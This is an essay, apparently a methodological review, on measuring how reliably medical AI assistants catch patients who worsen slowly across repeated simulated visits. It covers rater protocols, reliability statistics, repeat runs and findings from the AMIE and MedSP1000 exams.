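3. Freeze the guide. If a later problem forces a change, rescore that item in every transcript.
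4. Hide the assistant's name, the version of the case, the other raters' scores and any automated scores. Open one session at a time, and finish that session for all assistants before moving on.
5. Have two clinicians score the critical items in every trajectory. For the other items, double scoring a random quarter is probably enough.
6. Calculate agreement from the original scores, before anybody discusses them. Scores changed after a discussion show only that the raters talked.
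7. Send each split on a critical item to a third clinician, who scores it without knowing who gave which score. The majority decides, and the third clinician writes down the reason. If the same item keeps causing splits, the wording is at fault, and the team should report the results with and without it.
8. Slip some transcripts from the first week back in near the end, to see whether the raters have become stricter or more lenient.
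9. Publish the counts behind the statistics: how often both raters passed an item, both failed it, or split. Give agreement on failures alongside any kappa. Test the software on a table with an empty row as well. Palepu and colleagues had to correct five significance tests because their software mishandled such tables. In one of them, the p-value before adjustment for multiple tests went from about 10⁻²⁹ to 0.25.
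10. Bring in an automated grader only after it has passed the same checks against the clinicians' scores. Choose one from a different developer than the assistant's where possible. Clinicians should still read every trajectory that it fails on a critical item and a random sample of those it passes, since a missed failure can only be among the passes.

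## How many cases and repeat runs a result needs

A tester needs enough cases and runs to know whether a score would hold up with other patients and in repeat runs. Suppose an assistant sends Ruth to a clinician on day 9, as the panel planned, and both raters mark the item as done. The same assistant may still miss the next patient's slow bleed, and because its replies vary, it may not send Ruth to a clinician if the tester runs her case again.

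### Why medical exams use many cases

Medical educators call the first problem case specificity, meaning that an examinee who does well with one patient may do badly with the next. Vu and Barrows report that this happens even when two actors portray the same diagnosis but start with different complaints. An assistant that recognises heart failure when Ruth mentions her ankles could therefore miss it when she asks about a light supper.

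Exam researchers use a reliability coefficient, the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between examinees. An important exam usually needs at least 0.80. Most of the large acted-patient exams that Vu and Barrows reviewed reached only 0.50 to 0.60, although raters who watched the same performance agreed fairly well (0.68 to 0.79). Cees van der Vleuten and David Swanson had concluded in 1990 that an exam with few raters should use more cases and put fewer raters on each.

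*A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) pooled 188 reliability estimates from 39 studies. The average was 0.66 across stations and 0.78 across the items within a station. Reliability was higher in exams with more stations and in those with more examiners per station, so extra raters also help.

Reliability depends more on testing time than on the format of the exam. *Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) gives OSCE reliabilities of 0.54 for one hour of testing, 0.69 for two, 0.82 for four and 0.90 for eight. Oral exams, which are much less standardized, had almost the same figures. Each format's figures come from one study, so small differences between formats mean little. But the figures suggest that a team with a decent script for Ruth should write a script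 for another patient before refining hers.

### Splitting a score into its parts

Generalizability theory estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from each source. It treats each score as an overall average plus contributions from the examinee, the case, the rater and whatever is left over. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine of Australia* (Hoffman, Swanson and colleagues, 2024) applies it to an exam in which future intensive-care specialists each assess two real patients, with two examiners per patient.

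| Part | Share of variance | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate's ability | 25.0% | Nothing, since the exam is meant to measure it |
| Case | 63.4% | More cases |
| Examiner's strictness | 3.5% | More examiners |
| Leftover | 8.2% | More of either |

The exam's reliability was 0.42. Hoffman and colleagues calculated that reaching 0.80 would take 12 cases with one examiner each, or 11 cases with two. A second examiner on every case would nearly double the examiners' work and save only one case. But the examiners discussed their scores before recording them. Independent examiners would probably differ more, so a second one might be more useful.

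The Spearman-Brown formula gives the effect of adding cases. If one case has reliability r, then n similar cases have reliability

n × r ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

If r is 0.15, ten cases give a reliability of 1.5 ÷ 2.35 = 0.64, and reaching 0.80 takes 23 cases. With Hoffman's figure of 0.25 for one case and one examiner, the formula gives 12 cases to reach 0.80, which matches Hoffman's projection.

Some of the 63.4% is luck in who got the easier patient. Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, could separate out station difficulty because many of their 278 students in Mexico City met the same 18 stations. Differences in station difficulty made up 11.4% of the variance, and overall differences between students only 4.8%. Another 51% came from different students doing well at different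 stations, mixed with leftover noise. They report a reliability of 0.93, but their variance figures give about 0.63 for 18 stations.

A weakness of all this evidence is that it mixes the effect of the case with chance variation between attempts. A student sits each station once, so we can't tell whether she failed because she is bad at that kind of case or because she happened to perform badly in those eight minutes. Kreiter and Bergus (2007), in *Case Specificity*, ask whether all of the variation in a student's performance from case to case might be measurement error. Norman, Bordage and colleagues (2006) found that in written exams about 80% of the error variance came from differences between questions within a case, and little from the cases themselves. Two or three questions per case gave the best reliability.

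For a test of slow decline, both explanations lead to the same advice, which is to write more patients. Ruth's rubric has 25 items, but her case contains one decisive question, whether the assistant escalates by day 9, and only more patients can add decisions of that kind.

### Ranking assistants and counting failures

A test of assistants compares only a few of them, and the people who rely on it usually care more about how often an assistant misses a worsening patient than about how the assistants rank. The reliability of the ranking is a poor guide to how well the test measures that miss rate. If ten assistants each caught exactly 70% of worsening patients, the reliability would be zero, however precisely the test had measured the 70%.

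Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, recommends reporting the smallest difference between two systems that a test can detect. He had nine automated graders score 42 systems on general chat prompts, three times each. With 30 prompts, one grader and one run, the smallest detectable difference ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points on a 0-to-5 scale, depending on the set of prompts. The median improvement in 60 published results was 0.28 points. Many of those improvements may be real, but the tests could not reliably detect differences that small.

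Counting failures also makes the difficulty of the cases more important. Harder patients can lower every assistant's score and raise every failure rate without changing the ranking. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes relative error, which changes the order of scores, from absolute error, which also includes anything that shifts them all. Anand found that a test separated systems better when it used prompts on which they differed. Besides Ruth, a panel used for ranking could include patients chosen this way, but its failure rate would apply only to patients on whom assistants differ unusually widely.

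### What repeat runs add

If an assistant misses Ruth's decline in all five runs, each started with no memory of the others, it has a problem with cases like hers. If it misses her decline in only two of the five, chance plays a large part in the result. We can therefore answer Kreiter and Bergus's question for assistants by rerunning cases.

Recent studies have found that replies vary considerably between runs. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, sent 50 real patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times each, through ChatGPT and through the programming interface that most researchers use. They compared the clinical concepts in each pair of replies, such as diagnoses, tests and referrals. Even with the same model and route, only 62% to 66% of the concepts in either reply appeared in both. Switching between ChatGPT and the programming interface lowered the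 overlap only slightly, to 59% to 62%. The levels of care the replies named, such as self-care or an emergency visit, showed the same pattern. Two replies can mention different concepts and both be good.

Scores also vary between identical runs. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of whether models back up clinical claims with word-for-word quotes, GPT-5.4-mini scored 60.3, 68.8 and 66.7 in three identical rounds. A model that always scored 65 would have beaten it in the first round and lost in the other two. *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) collected ten answers to each of 60 cases and calculated the expected score of the worst one. This was about a third lower than the score for a single answer with the best model, MedGPT, and two-thirds lower with Gemini-2.5 and Qwen3-235B. These models are old now, but the measure is still useful because when ten users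 have the same complaint, one of them gets the worst of the ten answers.

None of these studies did repeat runs with a patient who returns for later sessions. Results could well vary more between such runs, because a chance difference in one session can affect the next. For example, if the assistant happens to tell Ruth on day 3 to weigh herself daily, it has a reason to ask for her weight on day 6.

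*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about medical records, defines several ways to summarise repeat runs. Suppose two assistants are each tested five times on the same 20 worsening patients. In each run, Assistant A has an 80% chance of catching any given patient's decline, while Assistant B always catches it in the same 16 patients and misses it in the other four.

| Summary of five runs | Assistant A (expected) | Assistant B |
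|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Patients caught in every run | 33% | 80% |
| Patients caught at least once | over 99% | 80% |
| Patients with the same result in every run | 33% | 100% |

The average best reflects what happens to users, because each user gets one run. The developer can use the other rows to see what to fix. Assistant B needs to improve with four kinds of patient, while Assistant A needs to become more consistent with every patient. The two assistants would look alike if each case were run only once.

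A team has to publish the number of runs with these figures, because the share of patients caught in every run can only fall as runs are added. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also reports how often two runs of the same task differ, which does not depend on the number of runs in the same way. The study ran small open-weight models five times on each of 50 tasks in a simulated medical record system. One model placed at least one order in 43 of the tasks, but in 26 of those it placed the order in only some of the runs. Current assistants are much stronger, so these rates are weak evidence about them.

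Testers should also check that each rerun generates new replies. Anand's first attempt to measure how consistent the graders were failed because a server had stored earlier replies and sent them back. In 99.8% of cases the "repeat" was an exact copy, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

### Sessions with one patient are not separate cases

A test with 120 patients and three sessions each produces 360 session scores, but they contain less information than 360 scores from different patients. If the assistant decides on day 3 that Ruth is tired because of her grandson, it may well still think so on day 6. The usual correction divides the number of sessions by

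1 + (m − 1) × c,

where m is the number of sessions per patient and c is the correlation between scores from the same patient. With three sessions and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2, so the 360 sessions are worth about 180 independent ones. With five sessions per patient it would be 3.

Treating all 360 results as independent makes the margins of error too narrow, by a factor of about 1.4 in this example. The simplest remedy is to resample whole patients when calculating the margin, as Liévin and colleagues did when they tested their assistant on 120 patients with three visits each. Timely escalation is measured only once per trajectory, however many sessions the trajectory has.

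Patients can also resemble each other. Ten versions of Ruth that differ only in their hobbies are closer to one case than to ten, so a team should resample them as a group.

### When the test finds no failures

If an assistant escalates on time in all 100 of 100 independent trajectories, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. With a 3% miss rate, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. When a test finds no misses, dividing 3 by the number of trajectories gives this upper limit approximately. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 trajectories without a miss, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

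With only 20 patients, a test with no misses is still compatible with a true miss rate as high as 14%, or 16% by the slightly more cautious formula that Bellibatlu and colleagues use. Running each patient five times produces 100 trajectories, but the limit is then somewhere between 14% and the 3% that 100 different patients would give. It is closer to 14% if runs of the same patient usually end the same way.

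Comparing two low failure rates is even harder. On 200 scenarios written to provoke unsafe behaviour, Liévin and colleagues' assistant recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4.0% of cases before training and 4.5% after. The 95% intervals were 1.5% to 7.0% before training and 2.0% to 7.5% after, so training could have made this failure noticeably rarer or more common. A team would need about 1,100 patients per assistant to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 4% to 2%, if each assistant met different patients.

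### Dividing the budget

Suppose a team can afford 60 trajectories of worsening patients per assistant. Let C be the variance between cases, R the variance between runs of the same case, n the number of cases and k the number of runs per case. The error variance of the measured miss rate is then

C ÷ n + R ÷ (n × k).

More runs shrink only the second term. The table assumes a true miss rate of 10%, with half the variance between cases and half between runs (C = R = 0.045).

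| Design | Standard error of the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 60 cases, 1 run each | 3.9 percentage points |
| 20 cases, 3 runs each | 5.5 percentage points |
| 6 cases, 10 runs each | 9.1 percentage points |

Repeat runs are worthwhile because a new case takes clinicians time to write and check, while a rerun needs only the conversation and the scoring. If new cases were free, the best design would be to run as many as possible once each. For a fixed budget, the best number of runs per case is √[(cost of a case ÷ cost of a run) × (R ÷ C)]. If a case takes six hours to write and two clinicians need 20 minutes each to score a run, the cost ratio is 9, and with C equal to R the best number is three runs per case. A pilot of ten cases with five runs each would give a rough idea of C and R. Cheaper scoring justifies more runs per case, but extra runs can't make up for a narrow set of patients.

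Human raters should each score a different mix of cases, so that one person's strictness does not affect the whole result. An automated grader usually scores everything, which partly reverses the medical schools' advice about cases and raters. If the grader gives higher scores to one assistant's style, it will do so in every case, and adding cases will not average that out. Anand estimated that with one grader from a pool of six current models, reliability could never exceed 0.80 to 0.93, depending on the prompt set, however many prompts the test had. On one set, two graders with 30 prompts did as well as one grader with 77. Running the same grader repeatedly does not help much either, because each run has the same bias.

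Anand almost removed this limit by having graders choose between two replies instead of scoring each one. But a system's reply won 8.6 percentage points more often when shown first than when shown second, so a tester would have to run both orders. A choice between two replies also doesn't show whether either assistant sent Ruth for care in time, so the team still needs at least two graders to score each assistant separately.

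## What the multi-visit exams run so far have found

The AMIE study is the best-documented exam in which human actors return as the same patient. *Nature* published it in June 2026, but Google's researchers ran the exam in November 2024 with a system built on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from May 2024. Specialists rated AMIE's plans above those of primary care physicians on most criteria. A newer model has since scored close to the maximum on much of a simulated version of the exam, but MedSP1000, the larger exam made from teaching cases, still looks hard. Much of this difference probably comes from how the two exams are scored.

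### How the AMIE exam ran

Twenty-one patient actors and 21 primary care physicians took part in Palepu and colleagues' study, about half in Canada and half in India. The physicians had a median of nine years' experience after residency. An actor played each of the 100 cases twice, once with AMIE and once with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. All conversations were by text chat. The actor met the same physician on all three visits, which were at least 24 hours apart.

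The cases covered 50 conditions, from asthma and migraine to heart failure and lung cancer, with two cases for each. In one case of each pair, the patient gave inconsistent information, had several illnesses at once, or both.

AMIE consists of two language-model agents. One chats with the patient, and the other searches a library of guidelines, drafts four management plans and merges them into one, which takes about 80 seconds. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* includes the chat agent's instructions, which for a return visit include referring to earlier visits, asking the patient about any changes and discussing changes to the plan. An assistant without such instructions might follow up less reliably.

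The exam tested the use of records more than memory, because the physicians could take notes and read transcripts of earlier visits, and AMIE kept a running summary of the patient across visits.

After each visit, AMIE and the physician filled in the same questionnaire about the diagnosis, tests, treatment and follow-up. Thirty specialists, three for each case, then rated the conversations and the answers without being told who had produced them. They may sometimes have guessed, because AMIE's instructions encouraged numbered lists and other formatting that a doctor typing in a chat window would probably use less.

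### Results visit by visit

The table gives the percentage of AMIE's plans, then of the physicians' plans, that the specialists rated favourably. The figures are the final ratings in the *Peer Review File*.

| Criterion | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall | 95 / 72 | 96 / 80 | 98 / 81 |
| No clinically significant error | 96 / 90 | 96 / 91 | 98 / 89 |
| Recommends appropriate tests | 83 / 72 | 94 / 75 | 92 / 79 |
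| Avoids inappropriate tests | 91 / 82 | 91 / 86 | 88 / 90 |
| Recommends appropriate treatments | 87 / 66 | 90 / 62 | 94 / 71 |
| Treatments precise enough | 96 / 62 | 95 / 65 | 95 / 67 |
| Follow-up appropriate | 100 / 100 | 100 / 97 | 99 / 95 |
| Chooses applicable guidelines | 91 / 87 | 92 / 94 | 91 / 92 |

The team compared AMIE with the physicians on 15 criteria at each of three visits. AMIE did significantly better in 26 of the 45 comparisons (seven at visit 1, ten at visit 2 and nine at visit 3), and the physicians did significantly better in none.

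AMIE's lead over the physicians in overall appropriateness narrowed from 23 percentage points on visit 1 to 16 on visit 2 and 17 on visit 3. The physicians improved, while AMIE had little room to improve. On avoiding inappropriate tests, the physicians went from nine points behind AMIE to two points ahead. The gap for appropriate treatments grew from 21 points to 28 on visit 2, the first visit with test results to act on, and then fell to 23. The team tested the gaps at each visit but did not test whether they changed from one visit to the next, so shifts of a few points may be due to chance.

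The physicians recommended appropriate treatments on only 62% to 71% of visits, yet about 90% of their plans contained no clinically significant error. The specialists apparently found many of these plans incomplete or vague rather than dangerous. Julie Jacko, a professor of health informatics at Edinburgh, similarly said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models* that many of AMIE's gains were in the precision and completeness of its plans rather than in clinical correctness. She added that the exam rewarded agreement with guidelines that AMIE was designed to retrieve.

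The counts partly support her. Of AMIE's 26 significant leads, six were in precision and ten in following or citing guidelines, but the other ten were in more basic matters, such as whether the plan recommended appropriate treatments.

The guidelines were British, while the physicians worked in Canada and India. When a referee asked whether this was fair, the team replied that the physicians had access to all 627 guidelines throughout and could read them without a time limit after each consultation. The physicians chose applicable guidelines about as often as AMIE, but the specialists judged their treatments consistent with the guidelines on only 75% to 79% of visits, compared with 91% to 97% for AMIE. Some physicians may have found the right guideline but followed their usual local practice when prescribing, which a British examiner would mark down but a local one might accept.

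Scores for separate visits also understate how many patients errors affect. AMIE's plans contained a significant error in four of the 100 cases on the first visit, four on the second and two on the third. Between four and ten patients therefore received at least one such plan, depending on how many received more than one. For the physicians, the range is 11 to 30.

The abstract of *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* calls AMIE "non-inferior" to the physicians. A non-inferiority trial normally sets in advance how much worse the new method may be, but the statistical tests that the team listed for the referees only look for a difference. This hardly matters where AMIE was far ahead. However, the data are compatible with AMIE being up to about ten points worse at avoiding inappropriate tests on visit 3.

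The team reports that the specialists rated AMIE's and the physicians' lists of possible diagnoses as equally appropriate, so AMIE's advantage did not come from better diagnosis. The actors preferred AMIE on most aspects of communication and rated it at least as highly as the physicians on the rest. In the ratings from the first version of the study, the physicians won more comparisons on shared decision-making as the visits went on, although AMIE's score stayed high. The physicians may have needed a visit or two to build a relationship by text chat.

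### What the referees objected to

The pheochromocytoma case that one referee called contrived was one of the 20 practice cases, so it was not in the exam. The team said it gave the case plenty of early clues to test recognition of a rare disease that doctors must not miss. It also published the list of conditions for all 120 cases. The practice and exam cases are different, but asthma, hypertension, urinary tract infection and the chronic lung disease COPD appear in both sets. These four conditions account for only eight of the 100 exam cases, so any advantage to AMIE was probably small.

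The same referee had a more serious objection to the physicians. The referee said that the doctor in one of the two sample cases, on rheumatoid arthritis, jumped to a conclusion and did not behave like a real doctor. Other physicians who saw the example agreed. The doctor in the other case seemed more normal. The team answered that it had picked the samples to show strengths and weaknesses on both sides, that doctors vary in real life too, and that consistency is a key difference between AI and humans.

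This answer is only partly convincing. Doctors vary, but 21 of them shared 100 cases, about five each, so a few who disliked typing or didn't take the exercise seriously could have lowered the average noticeably. AMIE went through each case once, so the exam didn't measure whether it would treat the same patient the same way twice. Weak performance by the doctors would make AMIE's lead less impressive, but it wouldn't affect AMIE's own ratings, which were high.

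The referees also complained that they could not check the claims. Google gave them access to AMIE, which one found slow and clunky. The company published half of its multiple-choice test on medicines but kept the model and part of the training data private for commercial reasons. In the third round of review, the referee who had questioned the physicians still felt unable to assess the paper. The team then agreed to release 2,483 pages containing all 120 scenarios with AMIE's conversations and questionnaire answers. The referee called this "an excellent contribution."

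The release leaves out the physicians' conversations because the team would have needed a new agreement with each of the 20 or so doctors. Outsiders can check whether the cases are realistic and AMIE's advice is sound, but they can check the human baseline only in the two samples. They also cannot test the system itself. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona Supercomputing Centre told the Science Media Centre that independent evaluation was impossible because AMIE is not open-source.

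The referee also objected to errors in AMIE's written reasoning. In a depression case, the reasoning included a warning for the patient about signs of heart attack and stroke, which had nothing to do with the illness or the drug. The final plan omitted the warning. The referee asked how often such errors occur and how often they lead to wrong answers. The team said clinicians would have to read more than 1,200 long reasoning records to find out, and left this to future work. In a test of missed decline, reading even a sample of the records would be useful, because it could show whether an assistant identified a change but did not mention it.

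### The rerun with simulated patients

A third referee asked whether AMIE's results came from its special design or from the underlying model. This prompted the rerun in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from June 2025, was both patient and grader. The team tested three models as the doctor, which were the original Gemini 1.5 Flash, the version specially trained for AMIE, and Gemini 2.5 Flash without special training. Each ran in four set-ups, from a plain prompt to the full AMIE system with step-by-step reasoning and the planning agent. Each of the 12 configurations was tested on 100 patients, with three visits per patient.

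The table shows the percentage of visits with a favourable grade on five of the 25 criteria.

| Criterion | Gemini 1.5 Flash, plain prompt | AMIE's trained model, plain prompt | AMIE's trained model, full system | Gemini 2.5 Flash, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 64.3 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |
| Appropriate decision on escalation | 90.3 | 85.0 | 89.7 | 98.0 |
| Appropriate management plan | 77.7 | 69.7 | 72.3 | 95.0 |
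| Monitors and adjusts the plan | 67.0 | 59.0 | 73.0 | 91.3 |
| Avoids inappropriate tests | 97.7 | 96.3 | 96.3 | 100.0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash with only a plain prompt outscored the full AMIE system from the human exam on 24 of the 25 criteria. The exception was asking about past illnesses, where AMIE scored 100% and the newer model 99.7%. Adding the full system to Gemini 2.5 Flash made little difference, and its score for appropriate plans fell from 95.0% to 93.7%.

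Gemini 2.5 Flash graded its own work, so its lead may be overstated. The comparison between the original Gemini 1.5 Flash and the version trained for AMIE is more trustworthy, because there Gemini 2.5 Flash was grading other models. The training made the model better at taking a history and worse at several things that matter when a patient returns. With a plain prompt, the share of visits with an appropriate escalation decision fell from 90.3% to 85.0%, out of 300 visits. It also fell by two to four percentage points in the other three set-ups, so the drop is probably not just chance.

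These figures don't show whether the trained model sent too many or too few patients for further care, because the grader could mark either as inappropriate. "Escalation" here means moving from text chat to a video call or an in-person appointment, which is narrower than getting Ruth to a clinician in time.

Training that rewards good conversation could plausibly have this effect. The team trained the model on simulated dialogues and on preferences between replies, and a warm, thorough reply can be preferred even if it doesn't send the patient for care. The team suggests that training may have weakened the model's general ability to follow instructions, but defends its choice of model by saying that good conversation was crucial to the exam. Without the special training, the full system would have scored higher on escalation (94.0%), management plans (79.0%) and monitoring (82.3%), which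 a developer who checked only the quality of the conversation would have missed.

Newer general models also did better on the multiple-choice test on medicines. On the 300 questions from American drug labels, AMIE got 59.0% right from memory and GPT-5 got 71.7%. With the labels available, the scores were 72.0% and 76.3%, although AMIE had to find the right label itself while GPT-5 was given it. After the third referee pressed the point, the team toned down its claims for AMIE's design and described the evaluation method as the lasting contribution.

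Scores on the simulated exam are also so high that a better model could hardly improve on them. With a plain prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored at least 95% on 20 of the 25 criteria. The team had already dropped two others, empathy and clear explanation, because nearly every configuration did well on them.

### Training on simulated patients

In August 2026, Liévin and colleagues used the AMIE cases to test the assistant they had trained in the ResidencyRL project. To train it, they started from Gemini 3.5 Flash and generated 57,000 cases for a simulated patient to act out. Some patients hid information or behaved in ways meant to make the assistant fail. An automated grader scored each consultation on diagnosis, management, screening, communication, documentation and style, with penalties for safety failures. Reinforcement learning then made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

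On the 120 three-visit cases, the trained assistant beat the original model in all six categories. Management reasoning rose from 80.1% to 88.4% and communication with patients from 83.7% to 92.2%. Liévin and colleagues say the training did not cover care over several visits, and they take the gains as evidence that the skills carry over. They may be right, but the multi-visit exam may mostly measure skills needed in any single consultation, such as asking good questions and explaining the plan. Distinguishing between these explanations would require separate scores for items that only a return visit makes possible, such as withdrawing earlier advice.

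The starting score of 80.1% is surprisingly low, since the older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 90% on every aspect of management reasoning in the AMIE rerun, with mostly the same patients. Gemini 3.5 Flash is unlikely to be worse, so the scoring was probably stricter. Percentages from different versions of this exam therefore cannot be compared.

The results on safety are mixed. When the simulated patients were difficult, training cut the rate at which the assistant failed to ask about warning signs by 31%. But on the scenarios written to provoke unsafe behaviour, training did not clearly change how often the assistant recommended care that was not urgent enough.

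In blind comparisons of the two assistants, clinicians preferred the trained one in 87.6% of 97 cases, so it had not merely learned to score well with an automated grader. The clinicians compared the overall impression, the information gathered and the plan, but an assistant they prefer overall can still fail to escalate in rare cases.

### The teaching cases

In MedSP1000, which Liang and colleagues released in June 2026, GPT-5.5 completed 60.4% of the checklist items. The cases come from 1,073 published teaching articles in 17 specialties, and include telling a diabetic patient about a medical error and assessing suicide risk in primary care. Unlike in AMIE's multi-visit exams, the patient does not usually come back days later for a new conversation.

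Twelve clinicians checked 100 of the converted cases and rated them an average of 4.78 out of 5 on criteria such as faithfulness to the source. The conversion seems to have worked well, so errors in it are unlikely to explain the low scores.

More computing power did not help much. On a subset of cases, GPT-5.5 completed 67.1% of the items when run normally. Choosing the best of several attempts raised this to 67.8%, and having several copies of the model confer like a hospital team raised it to 68.0%. More attempts should have caught many of the items missed through occasional slips, so the model probably missed the same items each time, perhaps because it did not treat them as necessary.

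Liang and colleagues conclude that current models are not yet reliable enough for safe clinical use. That may be true, but a score of 60.4% is weak evidence for it unless we know what a competent doctor would score on the same items. An experienced doctor might score lower than a student, as in the study by Hodges and colleagues, because teaching checklists include things that students must show an examiner.

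Some items may be impossible to earn in a given run. The paper's illustration of a stroke case includes an item for giving a drug if the patient's systolic blood pressure is above 185, but the only reading it shows is 175. The full case may include a higher reading earlier. If it doesn't, an assistant that correctly withholds the drug loses the point.

### Why one exam looks nearly solved

The difference in models cannot explain the contrast, since GPT-5.5 is newer than Gemini 2.5 Flash but got lower marks. The main reason is probably that the two exams are graded differently. In the AMIE rerun, the grader judged broad qualities of each visit, and "fair" or three out of five counted as favourable. In MedSP1000, the grader checks whether the assistant took about 15 specific actions per case. An assistant can be reasonably good on every broad quality and still leave out six of the 15 actions.

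The two kinds of score can be far apart. Suppose an assistant completes 15 of the 25 items on Ruth's rubric, or 60%, and is polite, asks sensible questions and gives no harmful advice. A grader asked whether each visit was at least fair might well say yes every time, for a score of 100%. A reader couldn't tell from either score whether the assistant told Ruth to contact her care team on day 9.

The AMIE cases also give the examinee more help. Test results arrive at the next visit even if nobody ordered them, as they did for Odozor. In MedSP1000, an assistant generally has to request a test to learn the result, so one missed request can make it fail several later items. AMIE's cases are all consultations that can take place by chat, while the teaching cases include emergencies and procedures that a chat model can only describe. Each AMIE case follows two published guidelines, whereas a teaching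 case is built around what its author wanted students to learn.

Anyone with the released AMIE material could measure how much of the contrast is due to scoring. For each of, say, 20 cases, clinicians would write a checklist of 15 items to mark as done or not done, without looking at AMIE's conversations, and then use it to score them. If AMIE completed only about 60% of the items in visits that the specialists had rated appropriate, scoring would explain most of the contrast, while 90% would mean that the AMIE cases were easier.

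## Whether these exams catch patients who get worse slowly

An exam over several sessions can expose an assistant that misses slow decline, provided the simulated patient doesn't say she is getting worse. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of these exams with single-message tests on the same worsening patients, for physical or mental illness, so it is unclear how many of these failures a single-message test would miss. The most closely related studies suggest that the difference could be large, but they point to different causes, and a developer needs to know the cause to fix the assistant.

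### Why the warning takes two sessions

Ruth's question about sleep on day 9 is a warning sign only when read alongside what she reported earlier. A single-turn benchmark can include her weights from day 3 and day 9 in one message, but then whoever wrote the message has already collected the readings, kept them and put them side by side, which an assistant talking to Ruth has to do itself.

Weight is easy to track because scales are accurate. An assistant has to estimate mood, pain or breathlessness from what the patient writes. If these estimates have independent errors with a typical size of s, the difference between two of them has a typical error of √2 × s. Suppose a patient's depression score rises by two points per session and each estimate is typically off by three. Between neighbouring sessions, the two-point rise is smaller than the typical error of 4.2, so it is hard to detect.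 Between the first and fifth sessions, the score rises by eight points and the typical error is still 4.2. An assistant that compares each session only with the previous one can therefore miss a decline that it would see by comparing with the first.

### Five ways to miss it

An assistant that leaves Ruth at home on day 9 may have failed in any of five ways. The tester can often find out which by rerunning the case with one thing changed.

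| What goes wrong | What happens on day 9 | What to change in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has no access to earlier sessions | It treats Ruth as a new patient | Give it the earlier transcripts |
| It has access but does not compare | It asks her weight, reads "81.1 kg" and moves on | Add a dated list of her weights, without comment |
| It holds to its first explanation | It blamed her tablets for her tiredness on day 3, and now blames them for her poor sleep | Keep the facts from earlier sessions but remove the assistant's own replies |
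| It accepts her reassurance | She says she is "much the same, really", and it stops asking | Remove the reassuring remark |
| It notices but does not escalate | It mentions the weight gain and tells her to raise it at the clinic on day 20 | Ask it directly how soon she needs care |

Replies vary from run to run, so the original version and each changed version need several runs. Two causes can also occur in the same case. For example, an assistant may never compare Ruth's weights because it decided a week earlier that the tablets were to blame.

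### The same facts in one message and over sessions

To isolate the effect of spreading the facts out, the tester presents the same case in two ways. One version runs over four sessions as usual. For the other, the writer puts everything Ruth would have said by the due session if asked, with the dates, into one message that ends with her question about sleep. The writer lists her weights as 78.0, 78.7, 79.6 and 81.1 kg but does not say that she is getting worse. A fresh copy of the assistant answers this message. The tester also runs both versions with the stable Ruth.

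Unlike the first version, the second reveals the facts gradually and requires the assistant to ask for them. A third version can separate these two effects by having Ruth volunteer each day's facts at the start of the session. If the assistant does worse here than when it gets all the facts in one message, it has trouble combining facts over time. If it does worse still in the second version, it isn't asking the right questions.

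Poor questioning could account for much of the loss in accuracy. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) turned exam cases into consultations and tested 15 models on both versions. The models were much less accurate in the consultations, and their accuracy stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns, although they kept asking relevant questions. Resident physicians in matched simulations were nearly twice as accurate and needed fewer turns.

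Both tests must also give the assistant the same number of chances to raise the alarm. By day 9 it has had four chances over several sessions, but only one in the single message. If it had a 4% chance of raising a false alarm in each session, independently, it would do so for 15% of stable patients over four sessions. The remedy is to use a fresh copy of the assistant for each of days 0, 3, 6 and 9, and give it all the facts up to that day in a single message. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) presents its cases in a similar way, in up to three rounds, each a single message containing everything the patient has disclosed so far.

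Finally, the tester should check that splitting a case over several turns hasn't lost or distorted any facts. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 exam cases into pieces for use over several turns, then joined the pieces back into one message. On average, accuracy on the rejoined cases was within 1% of accuracy on the originals, so the splitting did little damage.

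### A worked example

Suppose a team tests an assistant on 60 worsening patients and 60 matched stable patients. With all the facts in one message, the assistant catches 57 of the worsening patients. Over several sessions, it catches 45 by the due session and raises false alarms for nine of the stable patients.

| Worsening patients | Caught over sessions | Missed over sessions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
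| Caught in one message | 44 | 13 | 57 |
| Missed in one message | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 45 | 15 | 60 |

Sensitivity, the share of worsening patients caught, is 95% (57 of 60) for one message and 75% (45 of 60) over sessions. The false-alarm rate over sessions is 15% (9 of 60). These figures are rough because each group has only 60 patients. Over sessions, the 95% interval is about 63% to 84% for sensitivity and 8% to 26% for the false-alarm rate.

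Because the same patients appear in both versions, a paired test is suitable. McNemar's exact test uses only the 14 patients whose results differed between versions, leaving out the 46 whose results matched. If the presentation made no difference, each of the 14 would be equally likely to differ in either direction. The probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed 13 to 1 would then be 2 × (1 + 14) ÷ 2¹⁴, or about 0.002, so chance is a poor explanation. The estimated loss of sensitivity is 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 31.

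The 13 patients justify running the longer exam, because the assistant would have passed a single-message test on all of them. The two patients it missed in both versions suggest that it lacks some medical knowledge or that the cases are too hard. It may have been luck that the assistant caught one patient only over several sessions.

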